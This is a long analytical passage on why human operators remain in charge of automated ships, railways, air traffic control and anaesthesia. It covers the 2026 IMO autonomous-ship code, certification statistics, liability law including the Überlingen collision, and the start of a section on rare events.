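IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the first global code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships and the remote operations centres that control them, where a national authority finds existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The size threshold is 500 gross tonnage, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), though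 IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the code also applies to individual functions, so a ship with people aboard can come under it if software does some of the navigating.

Every ship must have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre, and several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at any moment. A master taking over must have enough time to understand the situation. If anyone is on board, the master should be too.

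The code also requires that crew and remote operators be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and intervene. They should always be ready to take over from an autonomous function, with ample time and enough information to do so. The means of overriding the navigation system must be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system. This amounts to supervisory control, in which a person keeps final authority however many tasks the software performs.

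If the ship leaves the conditions it was approved for, it must enter a predefined fallback state that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment. Finding a safe state is harder in a narrow channel than in open water. A ship that stops its engine keeps moving and loses much of its steering, and one that anchors may block the channel or swing into the bank. The code requires anchors that operators or software can release without a crew, but leaves each project to show that its fallback is safe.

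The IMO's MASS Code defines autonomy as the ability to choose actions without human intervention under specified conditions, so a person can supervise an autonomous ship without making its routine choices. This makes the conflict smaller than Friedman (2026) suggests in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which works from the draft text and sees a contradiction between calling a ship autonomous and requiring human oversight. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, raises the more practical concern that a master ashore may carry the responsibility without the information, time or means to act on it. The code addresses this danger in principle but sets few numerical limits, such as a maximum delay in the data link. It also leaves liability for accidents to other law.

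International federations of shipmasters and transport workers supported the emphasis on people. They were among the sponsors of Germany and others' *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), which proposed a new draft of the chapter on staffing and other human factors.

IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary code, start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. DNV notes that the mandatory code will take effect on that date at the earliest and that the committee expects it may have to revisit the timetable. The committee can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase ends.

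The code does not change the rules on compulsory pilotage or exemptions from it. It gives autonomous ships no privileges over conventional ones, and their operators are expected to identify the local rules that apply. It mentions pilots only in passing, as one of the third parties that a ship or its control centre may deal with, and does not settle whether a pilot may work remotely.

A crewless ship that must take a pilot therefore needs someone to provide a safe way to board, and a bridge for the pilot to work from. The pilot also counts as a person on board, so on a literal reading the master should be there too, though IMO may not have intended that. A port could avoid these problems by letting the pilot work beside the master in the remote operations centre, or by granting the remote master an exemption. Either way, someone with local knowledge would still take part, but the port would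 have to accept that this person was not on the ship.

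## Certification: proving that a machine is safe without a person behind it

A port that admits a ship with no pilot aboard, or a railway that lets software authorise a driver to pass a red signal, must first convince a regulator that this is safe. The worse a failure could be, the more evidence the regulator wants, and for the worst failures no practical amount of testing can provide enough. Relying on a person to catch the machine's mistakes cuts the required testing a hundredfold, at least on paper. This is a strong reason to keep an operator, but it can't fully explain why operators persisted, because regulators have also approved critical machines that have no human backup.

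### Safety cases and assurance levels

ASCOS, a European project on aviation certification, describes a safety argument as a hierarchy of claims supported by evidence. For software that issues clearances to aircraft, the top claim might be that it will cause a collision less often than some stated rate. The claims beneath it would be that engineers have found every way the software could cause a collision, and that something prevents or catches each one. Test results, design reviews and operating records support those claims. One of the claims can be that the controller will notice a wrong clearance and correct it, and this is often the easiest one to make.

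The strictness of the evidence depends on the assurance level. Engineers list what the system does, work out the worst plausible effect if each function fails, and read off the level. For large passenger aircraft the scheme looks like this:

| Worst plausible effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (usually loss of the aircraft) | 1 in 1 billion | A |
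| Hazardous (serious injuries or a few deaths) | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major (much higher workload, some injuries) | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |

Having an operator can reduce the evidence needed to certify a function. If engineers can argue that a pilot would notice the function's failure and land safely, the worst plausible effect is milder, so the function is assigned a lower level with easier evidence requirements.

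European railways use four safety integrity levels. The strictest, which covers interlockings, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for each function. Medical regulators usually ask for clinical trials that compare a device with current practice, rather than setting a maximum failure rate.

The aviation and rail figures apply to the whole system, and nobody measures the software against them directly. At Level A, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test it exhaustively by prescribed methods. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so a general standard is unlikely to require it. A Level A approval is therefore evidence of very careful work, and people infer a low failure rate from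 that.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If it does, the 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / T

To bring the bound on the failure rate down to one failure per billion hours, the test time T must be 3 billion hours. One machine would need about 340,000 years, and a single failure would make the test longer. Running many copies at once reduces the calendar time, but not enough for the strictest target.

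| Rate to show | One machine | 100 machines | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per billion hours | 342,000 years | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 3,420 years | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 34 years | 4 months | 30 hours |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), the classic statement of the problem, examined the possible shortcuts. Software does not wear out, but it still has a failure rate because the inputs that trigger its existing faults arrive unpredictably. One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one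 would take 340,000 years. The corresponding time for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that a little over a year of testing is enough. Flight controls process at least ten inputs a second, so the shortcut doesn't work for them. Controllers and signallers make decisions far more slowly, so a simulator could in principle run through centuries of their traffic. The results would be valid only if strange situations came up as often in the simulator as in real traffic, and nobody knows how often that is.

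Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate and sees a system run for T hours without a failure should put the chance of it surviving another t hours at T / (T + t). A year without a failure therefore justifies only a 50% chance of a second. They also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, but did not think it could make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

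By the same arithmetic, a medical trial proves little about rare harm. In Sedasys's main trial, none of the 496 patients sedated by the machine died, which could rule out only a death rate above about 1 in 165. Harvard's hospitals had one serious anaesthetic accident per 76,000 patients even before they adopted monitoring standards. Showing that an unattended machine does as well would take about 227,000 patients without an accident. Regulators accept trials of a few hundred patients because a clinician is present to rescue the patient, so the trials test the machine and the clinician together and provide very little evidence about the machine alone.

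### What a human backstop is worth

Suppose a person watches the machine and catches 99 of every 100 dangerous failures. The combined failure rate is then one hundredth of the machine's, so testers need to show only that the machine fails no more than once per ten million hours. They could do that with a thousand machines in about three and a half years.

The multiplication is valid only if the person is equally likely to catch a failure whatever its cause. Suppose 10 per cent of the machine's dangerous failures come from bad data that also appears on the person's screen, and the person catches none of those. The person then misses that 10 per cent plus 1 per cent of the rest, or about 11 per cent of all dangerous failures. This reduces the failure rate by a factor of about nine instead of a hundred, so the machine must be shown to fail only about once per 110 million hours. Difficult situations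 have a similar effect, since heavy traffic in a thunderstorm is hard for both the software and the controller.

The claim that a person catches 99 in 100 failures also needs evidence. By the same rule of three, demonstrating it would take about 300 failures in a row, all caught by the person. At one failure per ten million hours, 300 failures would take 3 billion hours to occur, and the human backstop was supposed to make a test of that length unnecessary. Trainers can plant failures in a simulator instead, but people in a simulator expect them. A safety case with a human backstop therefore still depends on a number that nobody has properly measured, which is now the person's failure rate rather than the machine's. Regulators have traditionally examined people less strictly than machines. They license a controller after a course and some assessments, without asking for a failure rate.

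Operating records can also cast doubt on the reliability figures specified for machines. In the 1990s the FAA installed a new voice switching and control system, which connects controllers with pilots and with one another. According to the National Research Council, one outage used up "hundreds of years" of the downtime that the specification allowed. For example, if a specification allowed three seconds of downtime a year, a 15-minute outage would use up 300 years of it. The Council's panel cited a personal communication and did not give the length of the outage, and one bad event cannot establish a long-run average. Still, if the specified figure had been right, an outage that bad on a newly installed system would have been very unlikely.

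The panel concluded that designers must assume any system will eventually fail and must provide for the human response. The voice switch also shows the limits of that advice, because even an alert controller cannot correct anything without being able to speak to the pilots.

### Replies to the statistical argument

The most obvious way to gather more evidence is to use fleet data, because machines in service accumulate hours much faster than machines on test. If software replaced the roughly 1,200 British signallers on duty at any moment, it would log about 10.5 million hours a year. Three years without a dangerous failure would support a claim of at most one per ten million hours, but a claim of one per billion would need 285 years without one. The hours must also come from the same software under the same conditions, so strictly speaking, each update restarts the count.

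Someone also has to permit the first three years of operation. Staged release addresses this by starting where a failure would do little harm or where a person can still step in, as Maastricht plans to do with night traffic and Denmark did with remote pilotage. Each time the person steps in, engineers learn about a failure without an accident, so they can measure the machine's own failure rate. This is probably the most practical of the replies, but it keeps an operator in place for years, and experience with quiet traffic is only weak evidence of how the machine would handle busy traffic.

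Redundancy works well against parts that wear out but less well against design errors, because programmers who work separately tend to find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, and that the experiments with multiple versions suggested they do not. Redundant hardware can also share a weakness. The National Research Council cites the airliner that crashed at Sioux City in 1989 after losing all three of its hydraulic systems.

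A more promising form of redundancy pairs a complex program with a checker simple enough to be free of faults. Suppose the program makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and engineers are 99.9 per cent confident that the checker is perfect. Whether the program errs in a given hour does not depend on whether the checker has a fault, so engineers can multiply the two probabilities, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000, to get one failure per ten million hours. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that a faulty checker would miss every error. The remaining worry is a mistake in the specification used to build both.

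Formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, so if the proof and its assumptions are right, there is no failure rate to estimate. The drawback has been cost. Autexier, a researcher at the German AI centre DFKI, writes that engineers use formal methods only where high integrity levels require them or where failures would be extremely expensive.

### Why interlockings need no one behind them

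Railway interlockings meet the conditions for proof unusually well. An engineer can write down everything that must be true before a signal turns green, and each rule involves only a few items that are either true or false. A large station has too many combinations to test one by one, but software can check them all because the rules are simple. Trains can also stop if something goes wrong.

Neither choosing an order for late trains nor controlling aircraft has any of these advantages. Nobody has written a complete specification of good air traffic control, and aircraft cannot stop while the computer restarts. The size of the program matters less than having a complete specification. Engine controllers on modern airliners run substantial programs, and the pilot cannot take over manually if they fail, yet regulators approve them because engineers can say exactly what an engine controller must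 do.

Even for an interlocking, a proof covers the logic but not the installation. At Clapham Junction in 1988, an old wire that a technician had left in place kept a signal from turning red, and 35 people died in the resulting collision.

### Europe's rules for AI in aviation

Machine learning makes the specification problem worse, because a trained model gets its behaviour from data and engineers cannot trace that behaviour line by line to requirements. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has developed the most detailed response. Its March 2024 concept paper sorts AI systems by how much authority they have.

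| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides information or suggests a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | May choose and carry out actions | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

A separate scale of assurance levels covers the harm a failure could do. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only below the two strictest levels, both for aircraft and for air traffic management, and models trained on unlabelled data only at low levels. It cited the lack of operating experience and promised to revisit the limits. Where engineers cannot fully explain or verify a model, EASA suggests monitoring its output and switching to a conventional backup. It also raises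 the longer-term possibility of "licensing" an AI agent, an idea close to what Project Bluebird tried when it put software through a controller's course.

Binding rules have moved more slowly than the guidance. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, which it says responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second will follow. The second is meant to connect the general requirements to existing aviation law. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list the regulations on air traffic management and controllers' licences among those to amend. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the first proposal deliberately limits how critical AI systems may be initially and bars them from learning while in service. The European Cockpit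 Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that even limited authority for AI went too far in safety-critical work. Its members have jobs at stake, but its demand that AI meet the same standards as other equipment is reasonable.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) still listed the certification of advanced automation as an open question. A June 2026 draft begins to address it by extending the guidance to Level 3, which includes operations that a person monitors remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

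mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft, describes two substitutes for a person on the spot. With remote oversight, someone steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate automatic system does the watching. Both depend on the independence assumption again, since an alert is useless if the fault also silences it, and an automatic overseer may share the blind spots of the system it oversees. The draft would also let an AI system that makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally given no credit for accidents prevented, so this would be a real change, but the exception leaves the hardest cases where they were.

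In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested asking applicants whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. If regulators press that question, applicants will find it harder to justify relying on a human backstop.

### Software proofs written by AI

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the formal methods firm Theorem published machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with earlier verification work, which took experts years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, far more than people could read.

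Nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, well-tested proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model tries again. Trust in the result depends on the checker, regardless of what wrote the proof. This arrangement removes much of the cost, which was the main objection to formal proof.

The proven properties are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs below 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs cannot crash, corrupt memory or fail their own built-in checks. Air traffic software could have all of these properties and still clear two aircraft to the same height at the same place. To prove that it never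 does so, someone would first have to define a safe clearance mathematically, including what to assume about wind and slow pilots. Bluebird's researchers are still working on that definition. Proofs about ordinary program code are also of little use in predicting what a neural network will decide, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

Proofs that take little work to produce could matter most for the checker in the two-part design. An unverified AI would propose clearances, and a small proved program would block any that did not leave the aircraft safely separated even if no further instruction followed. The checker would act much like a railway interlocking. EASA already applies a similar principle to tools: one used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. The design has a weakness that railways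 avoid because trains can stop. If the checker rejects every proposal, the aircraft keep flying towards one another, and something still has to choose a clearance.

### How far certification explains each job

Certification does least to explain why signallers still do their routine work. Automating the choice of which train goes first requires far less safety evidence than the interlocking does, yet a signaller is still in charge of it. Certification better explains why signallers are still needed in degraded mode, when equipment has failed. Software that authorised drivers to pass red signals would need a strong safety case of its own, and nobody seems to have made one.

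Certification has not yet been an obstacle to automating ship pilots' work, because no one has offered a regulator software that can do their job in any port. The crewless vessels that do operate commercially mostly fit the certification explanation. Reach Subsea's are small and carry nobody, so a failure endangers few people. But a crew also costs the most relative to the work done on small vessels, so the savings explanation fits equally well.

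In anaesthesia, certification is much of the reason the anaesthetist has authority over the machine. Regulators approved dosing systems after fairly small trials on the condition that an anaesthetist supervise them, and would have required far larger trials otherwise. Certification explains less of why the anaesthetist is present, because the machines cannot open a blocked airway and an anaesthetist would still be needed for that under more lenient rules.

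Certification better explains why air traffic controllers may keep their jobs in the future than why they have kept them so far. No regulator refused AERA 3, which was abandoned along with the computers it was meant to run on. The FAA's planning tool, SMART, stays outside the control loop and went nationwide within 50 days, so light requirements do speed up adoption, but people still approve its recommendations. A system that issued clearances without human supervision would probably fall under the strictest assurance levels, where EASA does not yet accept machine learning. It would also lack the short specification of a railway interlocking and would have no safe way to stop.

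## Liability: who answers for an accident

A person whom regulators accept as the safeguard against a machine's failures may also be held responsible for them. According to the liability explanation, manufacturers and employers keep operators for this reason. The court record supports only part of this explanation. Operators sometimes go to prison or lose their licences, but they rarely pay for the damage, so removing them would often not change who pays.

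### Four kinds of responsibility

Operational responsibility is the duty to control the process, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Civil liability is the duty to pay for damage. Criminal liability means a court can fine or imprison someone for an offence. Professional discipline means a regulator or employer can withdraw someone's permission to work.

| Job | Controls the process | Usually pays damages | May face prosecution | Can stop the operator working |
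|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Controller | State or air traffic company, sometimes an equipment maker | Controller, managers, technicians | Aviation regulator |
| Rail signaller | Signaller | Railway company | Signaller, railway company | Employer |
| Anaesthetist | Anaesthetist | Doctor's insurer or the hospital, sometimes a device maker | Anaesthetist | Medical or nursing board |
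| Ship pilot | Pilot directs, master commands | Shipowner, through an insurer | Pilot, master, owner, port | Pilotage authority |

Most legal systems make employers pay damages for their employees' negligence at work. In the United States, people injured by a federal air traffic controller's mistake must sue the government rather than the controller. A manufacturer pays if a defect in its product caused the harm, and in many countries the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

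Criminal courts focus more on individuals. In 2016 a signaller at Bad Aibling in Germany, distracted by a game on his phone, used a special signal that let a train bypass the normal protection, and it hit another train on a single track. Twelve people died, and a court sentenced the signaller to three and a half years in prison. After the Clapham Junction accident, however, which began with a loose wire left by a technician, a court fined British Rail £250,000 but no individual stood trial.

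Prosecution can disrupt an operator's career for years, even if it ends in acquittal. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, describes a controller who was prosecuted and acquitted on all charges. The whole process, through to the controller's return to full duties, took more than eight years.

### The pilot directs, the master commands and the owner pays

A ship's master remains in command while following a pilot's advice, but the law gives the master some reason to hesitate before overruling the pilot. In Canada, a master who reasonably believes the pilot is endangering the ship may take over, but must then explain why in a written report within three days, according to *Pilotage Law* by the ship insurer Gard.

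Under Britain's *Pilotage Act 1987*, compulsory pilotage does not affect the owner's or master's liability for damage, and the pilot's own liability is limited to £1,000 plus the pilotage charge. If a pilot who charges £3,000 makes a mistake and the ship does £5 million of damage to a quay, the pilot owes at most £4,000, less than a thousandth of the loss. A company that supplies pilots to a harbour authority normally has a limit of £1,000 for each pilot it employs there, so one with 40 pilots would owe at most £40,000. Ireland's *Harbours Act, 1996* set the pilot's limit even lower, at a bond of no more than £100 plus the charge.

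Under Britain's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894*, neither the owner nor the master of a ship was liable for the fault of a pilot the law required them to take. Victims could sue only the pilot, who was unlikely to have the money. The Pilotage Act 1913 made the owner and master liable as if pilotage were voluntary, according to the legal publisher i-law. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result in the 1860s in a case about the steamship China. It held that victims could claim against the ship itself even though the law had required it to take a pilot.

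The British reversal is a rough test of the liability explanation. Before it, shipowners did not have to pay for a compulsory pilot's mistakes. The reversal made them liable, yet compulsory pilotage has lasted for more than a century since. The test is imperfect because harbour authorities decide whether pilotage is compulsory, and they have little money at stake. In *Oceangas v Port of London Authority* (1993), an English court held that an authority undertakes to supply a qualified pilot, not to pilot the ship.

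Caps on damages do not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. In 2007 the container ship Cosco Busan hit the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in fog with a pilot directing it, and spilled about 53,000 gallons of oil. The pilot went to prison for ten months, the ship's management company paid a $10 million fine, and the owner and operator later settled civil claims for $44.4 million. Youde points out in *Criminality in the Law of Marine Pilotage* that the 1987 Act also makes it a crime for a master to fail to engage an authorised pilot who offers to serve where pilotage is compulsory.

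### What the autonomous-ship code leaves open

IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships requires a human master, who may be ashore. Leite Neves da Luz stresses that this settles only operational responsibility. The code does not determine who is civilly or criminally liable, or to whom the law should attribute the software's actions. According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, IMO had already identified liability and the roles of master and remote operator as priorities in a 2021 review of its treaties. It also found that "fault", "negligence" and "intention" needed further thought where autonomous technology causes harm.

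Suppose a crewless ship sinks a moored barge that its software failed to recognise, and the master, in a control centre ashore, had ten seconds' warning. Under the international collision convention of 1910, the barge's owner must show that someone on the ship's side was at fault. The master may not have had time to react, and the programmers may have followed good practice. A court might decide that the shipowner was at fault for sailing with that software, but the code offers no guidance on this. Shipowners can cap their total liability under a 1976 convention. It is unclear whether a software supplier could do the same, so the supplier might face a larger claim than the owner.

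The code does make it easier to find out what happened in an accident. Leite Neves da Luz notes that systems should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, and that software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. By using the code, national authorities may also shape what the industry treats as reasonable conduct, which would matter in a negligence case.

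The gap is narrower for oil spills from tankers, because the owner pays regardless of fault. Friedman is also concerned that a spill caused by an autonomous ship might not count as pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines pollution as something people do. This seems unlikely, because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and people decide to send the ship to sea.

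### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, controlled both from Zurich. Each aircraft carried the collision-avoidance equipment TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, gives this sequence:

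| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; within about two seconds both crews start to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction and places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right, when it is to the left |
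| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had no display showing that instruction.

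BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. The systemic causes it named were that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. German law limits such an investigation to preventing future accidents, so the report did not assign blame or liability.

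Several courts did, and they reached different people:

| Court | Held responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Konstanz, Germany, 2006 | German state | Liable to the Russian airline; the parties settled during the appeal |
| Bülach, Switzerland, 2007 | Three Skyguide managers and a maintenance project leader | Suspended one-year prison sentences for the managers and a suspended fine for the project leader |
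| Barcelona, 2010 | TCAS makers, in part | $10.5 million for 30 deaths |
| Barcelona, on appeal, 2012 | TCAS makers alone | $66.5 million |
| Spanish Supreme Court, 2015 | TCAS makers, jointly with Zurich control | One maker's damages halved |

The German state lost because the court found that Germany had never validly transferred control of its airspace to Switzerland, Business Recorder reported. Germany therefore could not pass the liability on to Skyguide.

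Prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees over the collision. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007) reports the court's view that having two controllers on duty could have prevented it. Maintenance that night had affected monitoring and cut the main telephone line, so German controllers who saw the danger could not get through. Some defendants blamed Peter Nielsen, the controller on duty. According to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*, the judge replied that none of them could be excused because someone else might have prevented the disaster.

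Skyguide's chief executive was not among the accused. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) attributes this to a lack of direct responsibility and of awareness of conditions in the organisation. Under this reasoning, senior managers are less likely to be charged if they don't know how their control rooms work at night.

The Spanish cases concerned the two American companies that made TCAS, Honeywell and ACSS. According to *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), the first court found only one defect, a pilot's guide that did not make clear that TCAS took priority over a controller. It assigned 60 per cent of the responsibility to the air traffic company, 20 per cent to the crew and 20 per cent to the manufacturers. The appeal court blamed the manufacturers alone.

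The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), the final ruling, upheld the findings of a manufacturing defect and inadequate information. When the Tupolev's crew did not follow TCAS's instructions, the equipment failed to reverse its advice to both aircraft, as it should have. But the court overturned the finding of a design defect, because the makers had to build to a specification that the US regulator had approved and that they could not change alone. An improved version was not approved until April 2009.

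The Spanish court considered the control centre's failures about as serious as the manufacturers', so it halved ACSS's damages under Arizona law. Honeywell got no reduction, because under New Jersey law a defendant cannot pass part of the blame to someone the victims have not sued in the same case. If the manufacturers' original shares were equal, the two companies' total fell from $66.5 million to about $50 million.

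None of these rulings decided who should have authority in such a conflict. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, had already changed its rules in November 2003, years before any court decided who should pay, so that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. The change moved authority in the last seconds before a possible collision from the controller to a machine and the pilots who follow it.

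### The moral crumple zone

Nielsen never stood trial. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision stabbed him to death. Nielsen had been working alone with degraded equipment, and he gave his first warning 43 seconds before the collision.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the nearest person takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Elish does not claim that anyone has to plan this. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, in which public accounts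 focused more on the operators' errors than on the automation that had confused them.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

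That case also supports an objection to the idea, because police said the driver had been streaming a television programme. An operator with limited control can still neglect the part of the job that remains, as the signaller at Bad Aibling did. Calling every convicted operator a crumple zone would make the concept useless for distinguishing scapegoats from people who were at fault.

Another objection is that courts often blame people other than the operator. Starrantino and Finocchiaro see the Swiss convictions as part of a shift of criminal blame from front-line staff to managers. Überlingen is weaker evidence of this shift than it looks, though, because the most obvious front-line defendant was dead. Still, the Swiss court acquitted the controller who had been on a break, partly because working with one controller was normal practice in light traffic.

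Elish's crumple zone describes what happens after an accident, which is its main limit as an explanation of why operators persisted. An organisation may benefit from having an operator to blame without having kept the operator for that purpose. The blamed operator also pays little of the financial cost, as the pilot's £4,000 shows.

### Would manufacturers take on the risk?

The liability explanation is stronger when applied to manufacturers. If software only recommends and a controller decides, a bad decision is likely to count as the controller's negligence, for which the employer pays, but if the software acts alone, the same decision may count as a product defect, for which the manufacturer could be liable. Suppose a company sells such software for $20 million and expects it to cause one $500 million collision in a thousand years. The average cost is only $500,000 a year, but a single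 claim could bankrupt the company. The company would be safer selling decision support and stating in the manual that the user remains responsible.

Insurance exists for losses like this. Shipowners already insure one another against very large claims through mutual associations, and aircraft makers bear the risk of fatal defects. But an insurer with no operating record to consult must charge more to cover its own uncertainty, so the obstacle is largely the same shortage of evidence that troubles regulators. Premiums can fall as the evidence improves. American anaesthetists' malpractice premiums fell by roughly a third in real terms between 1985 and 2005, a period when monitoring improved greatly.

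The manufacturers' argument fits anaesthesia poorly in other ways. An American anaesthetist usually carries personal malpractice insurance and is an obvious defendant when a patient comes to harm, whatever machine was in use. The makers of the most strictly regulated devices have considerable protection, because the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) barred most state-law claims over the design of a device that the FDA had approved through its full review. Sedasys had that kind of approval, and Johnson & Johnson had been willing to sell it for use without an anaesthetist. This did not leave the company fully exposed, however, because an injured patient could still have sued the examining doctor and nurse.

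Governments have even less reason to keep controllers to shield themselves from liability, because they often pay for controllers' mistakes already. American law lets victims sue the federal government for a controller's negligence, but not for the government's policy decisions. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied that exemption to the way the FAA certifies aircraft. It might also cover a decision to replace controllers with software, in which case automation could reduce the government's liability.

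Some companies have accepted liability for machines with no operator. A metro company already pays for its drivers' errors, so it takes on little new legal risk by running trains without them. In 2015 Volvo promised to accept full liability for its cars whenever they drove themselves, which carried little risk because it did not yet sell any that could. In Britain, a 2018 act makes insurers compensate the victims of a self-driving car, and the insurers can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a 2024 act, the person in the driving seat will not be guilty of an offence because of how the car drove itself. These acts show that lawmakers can move liability when they want a technology to spread, though a car crash costs far less than the loss of an airliner.

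If liability were the main reason operators kept their jobs, they should disappear sooner where owners pay for accidents regardless of fault. Tanker owners have paid for oil spills this way since the 1970s, yet port authorities still commonly require pilots for tankers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because port authorities fear tanker accidents most.

Liability therefore explains why people remain in charge more convincingly than it explains how many are employed. It gives manufacturers a reason to label their products as advisory, and everyone involved a reason to want a named person in charge. But one accountable supervisor in each control centre would be enough for that. Network Rail keeps its signallers because they have work to do, and the company would pay for most of their mistakes anyway.

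## Rare events: how often people are needed and how well they cope

Whatever the courts decide, employers have a practical reason to keep operators, since sooner or later something happens that the machine's designers did not foresee. People have dealt with such rare events many times, and investigators have documented some cases in detail. It is much less certain that operators prevent more accidents than they cause. Automation also makes such events harder for operators to handle, because it takes away the everyday practice they need.

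### The US ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, controllers at several US en route centres began to lose radio and radar intermittently. The FAA blamed "communication issues" and halted departures nationwide (Altman and Rogoway, *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*, 2026). The halt lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) describes the nationwide halt as only the second since the attacks of September 2001.

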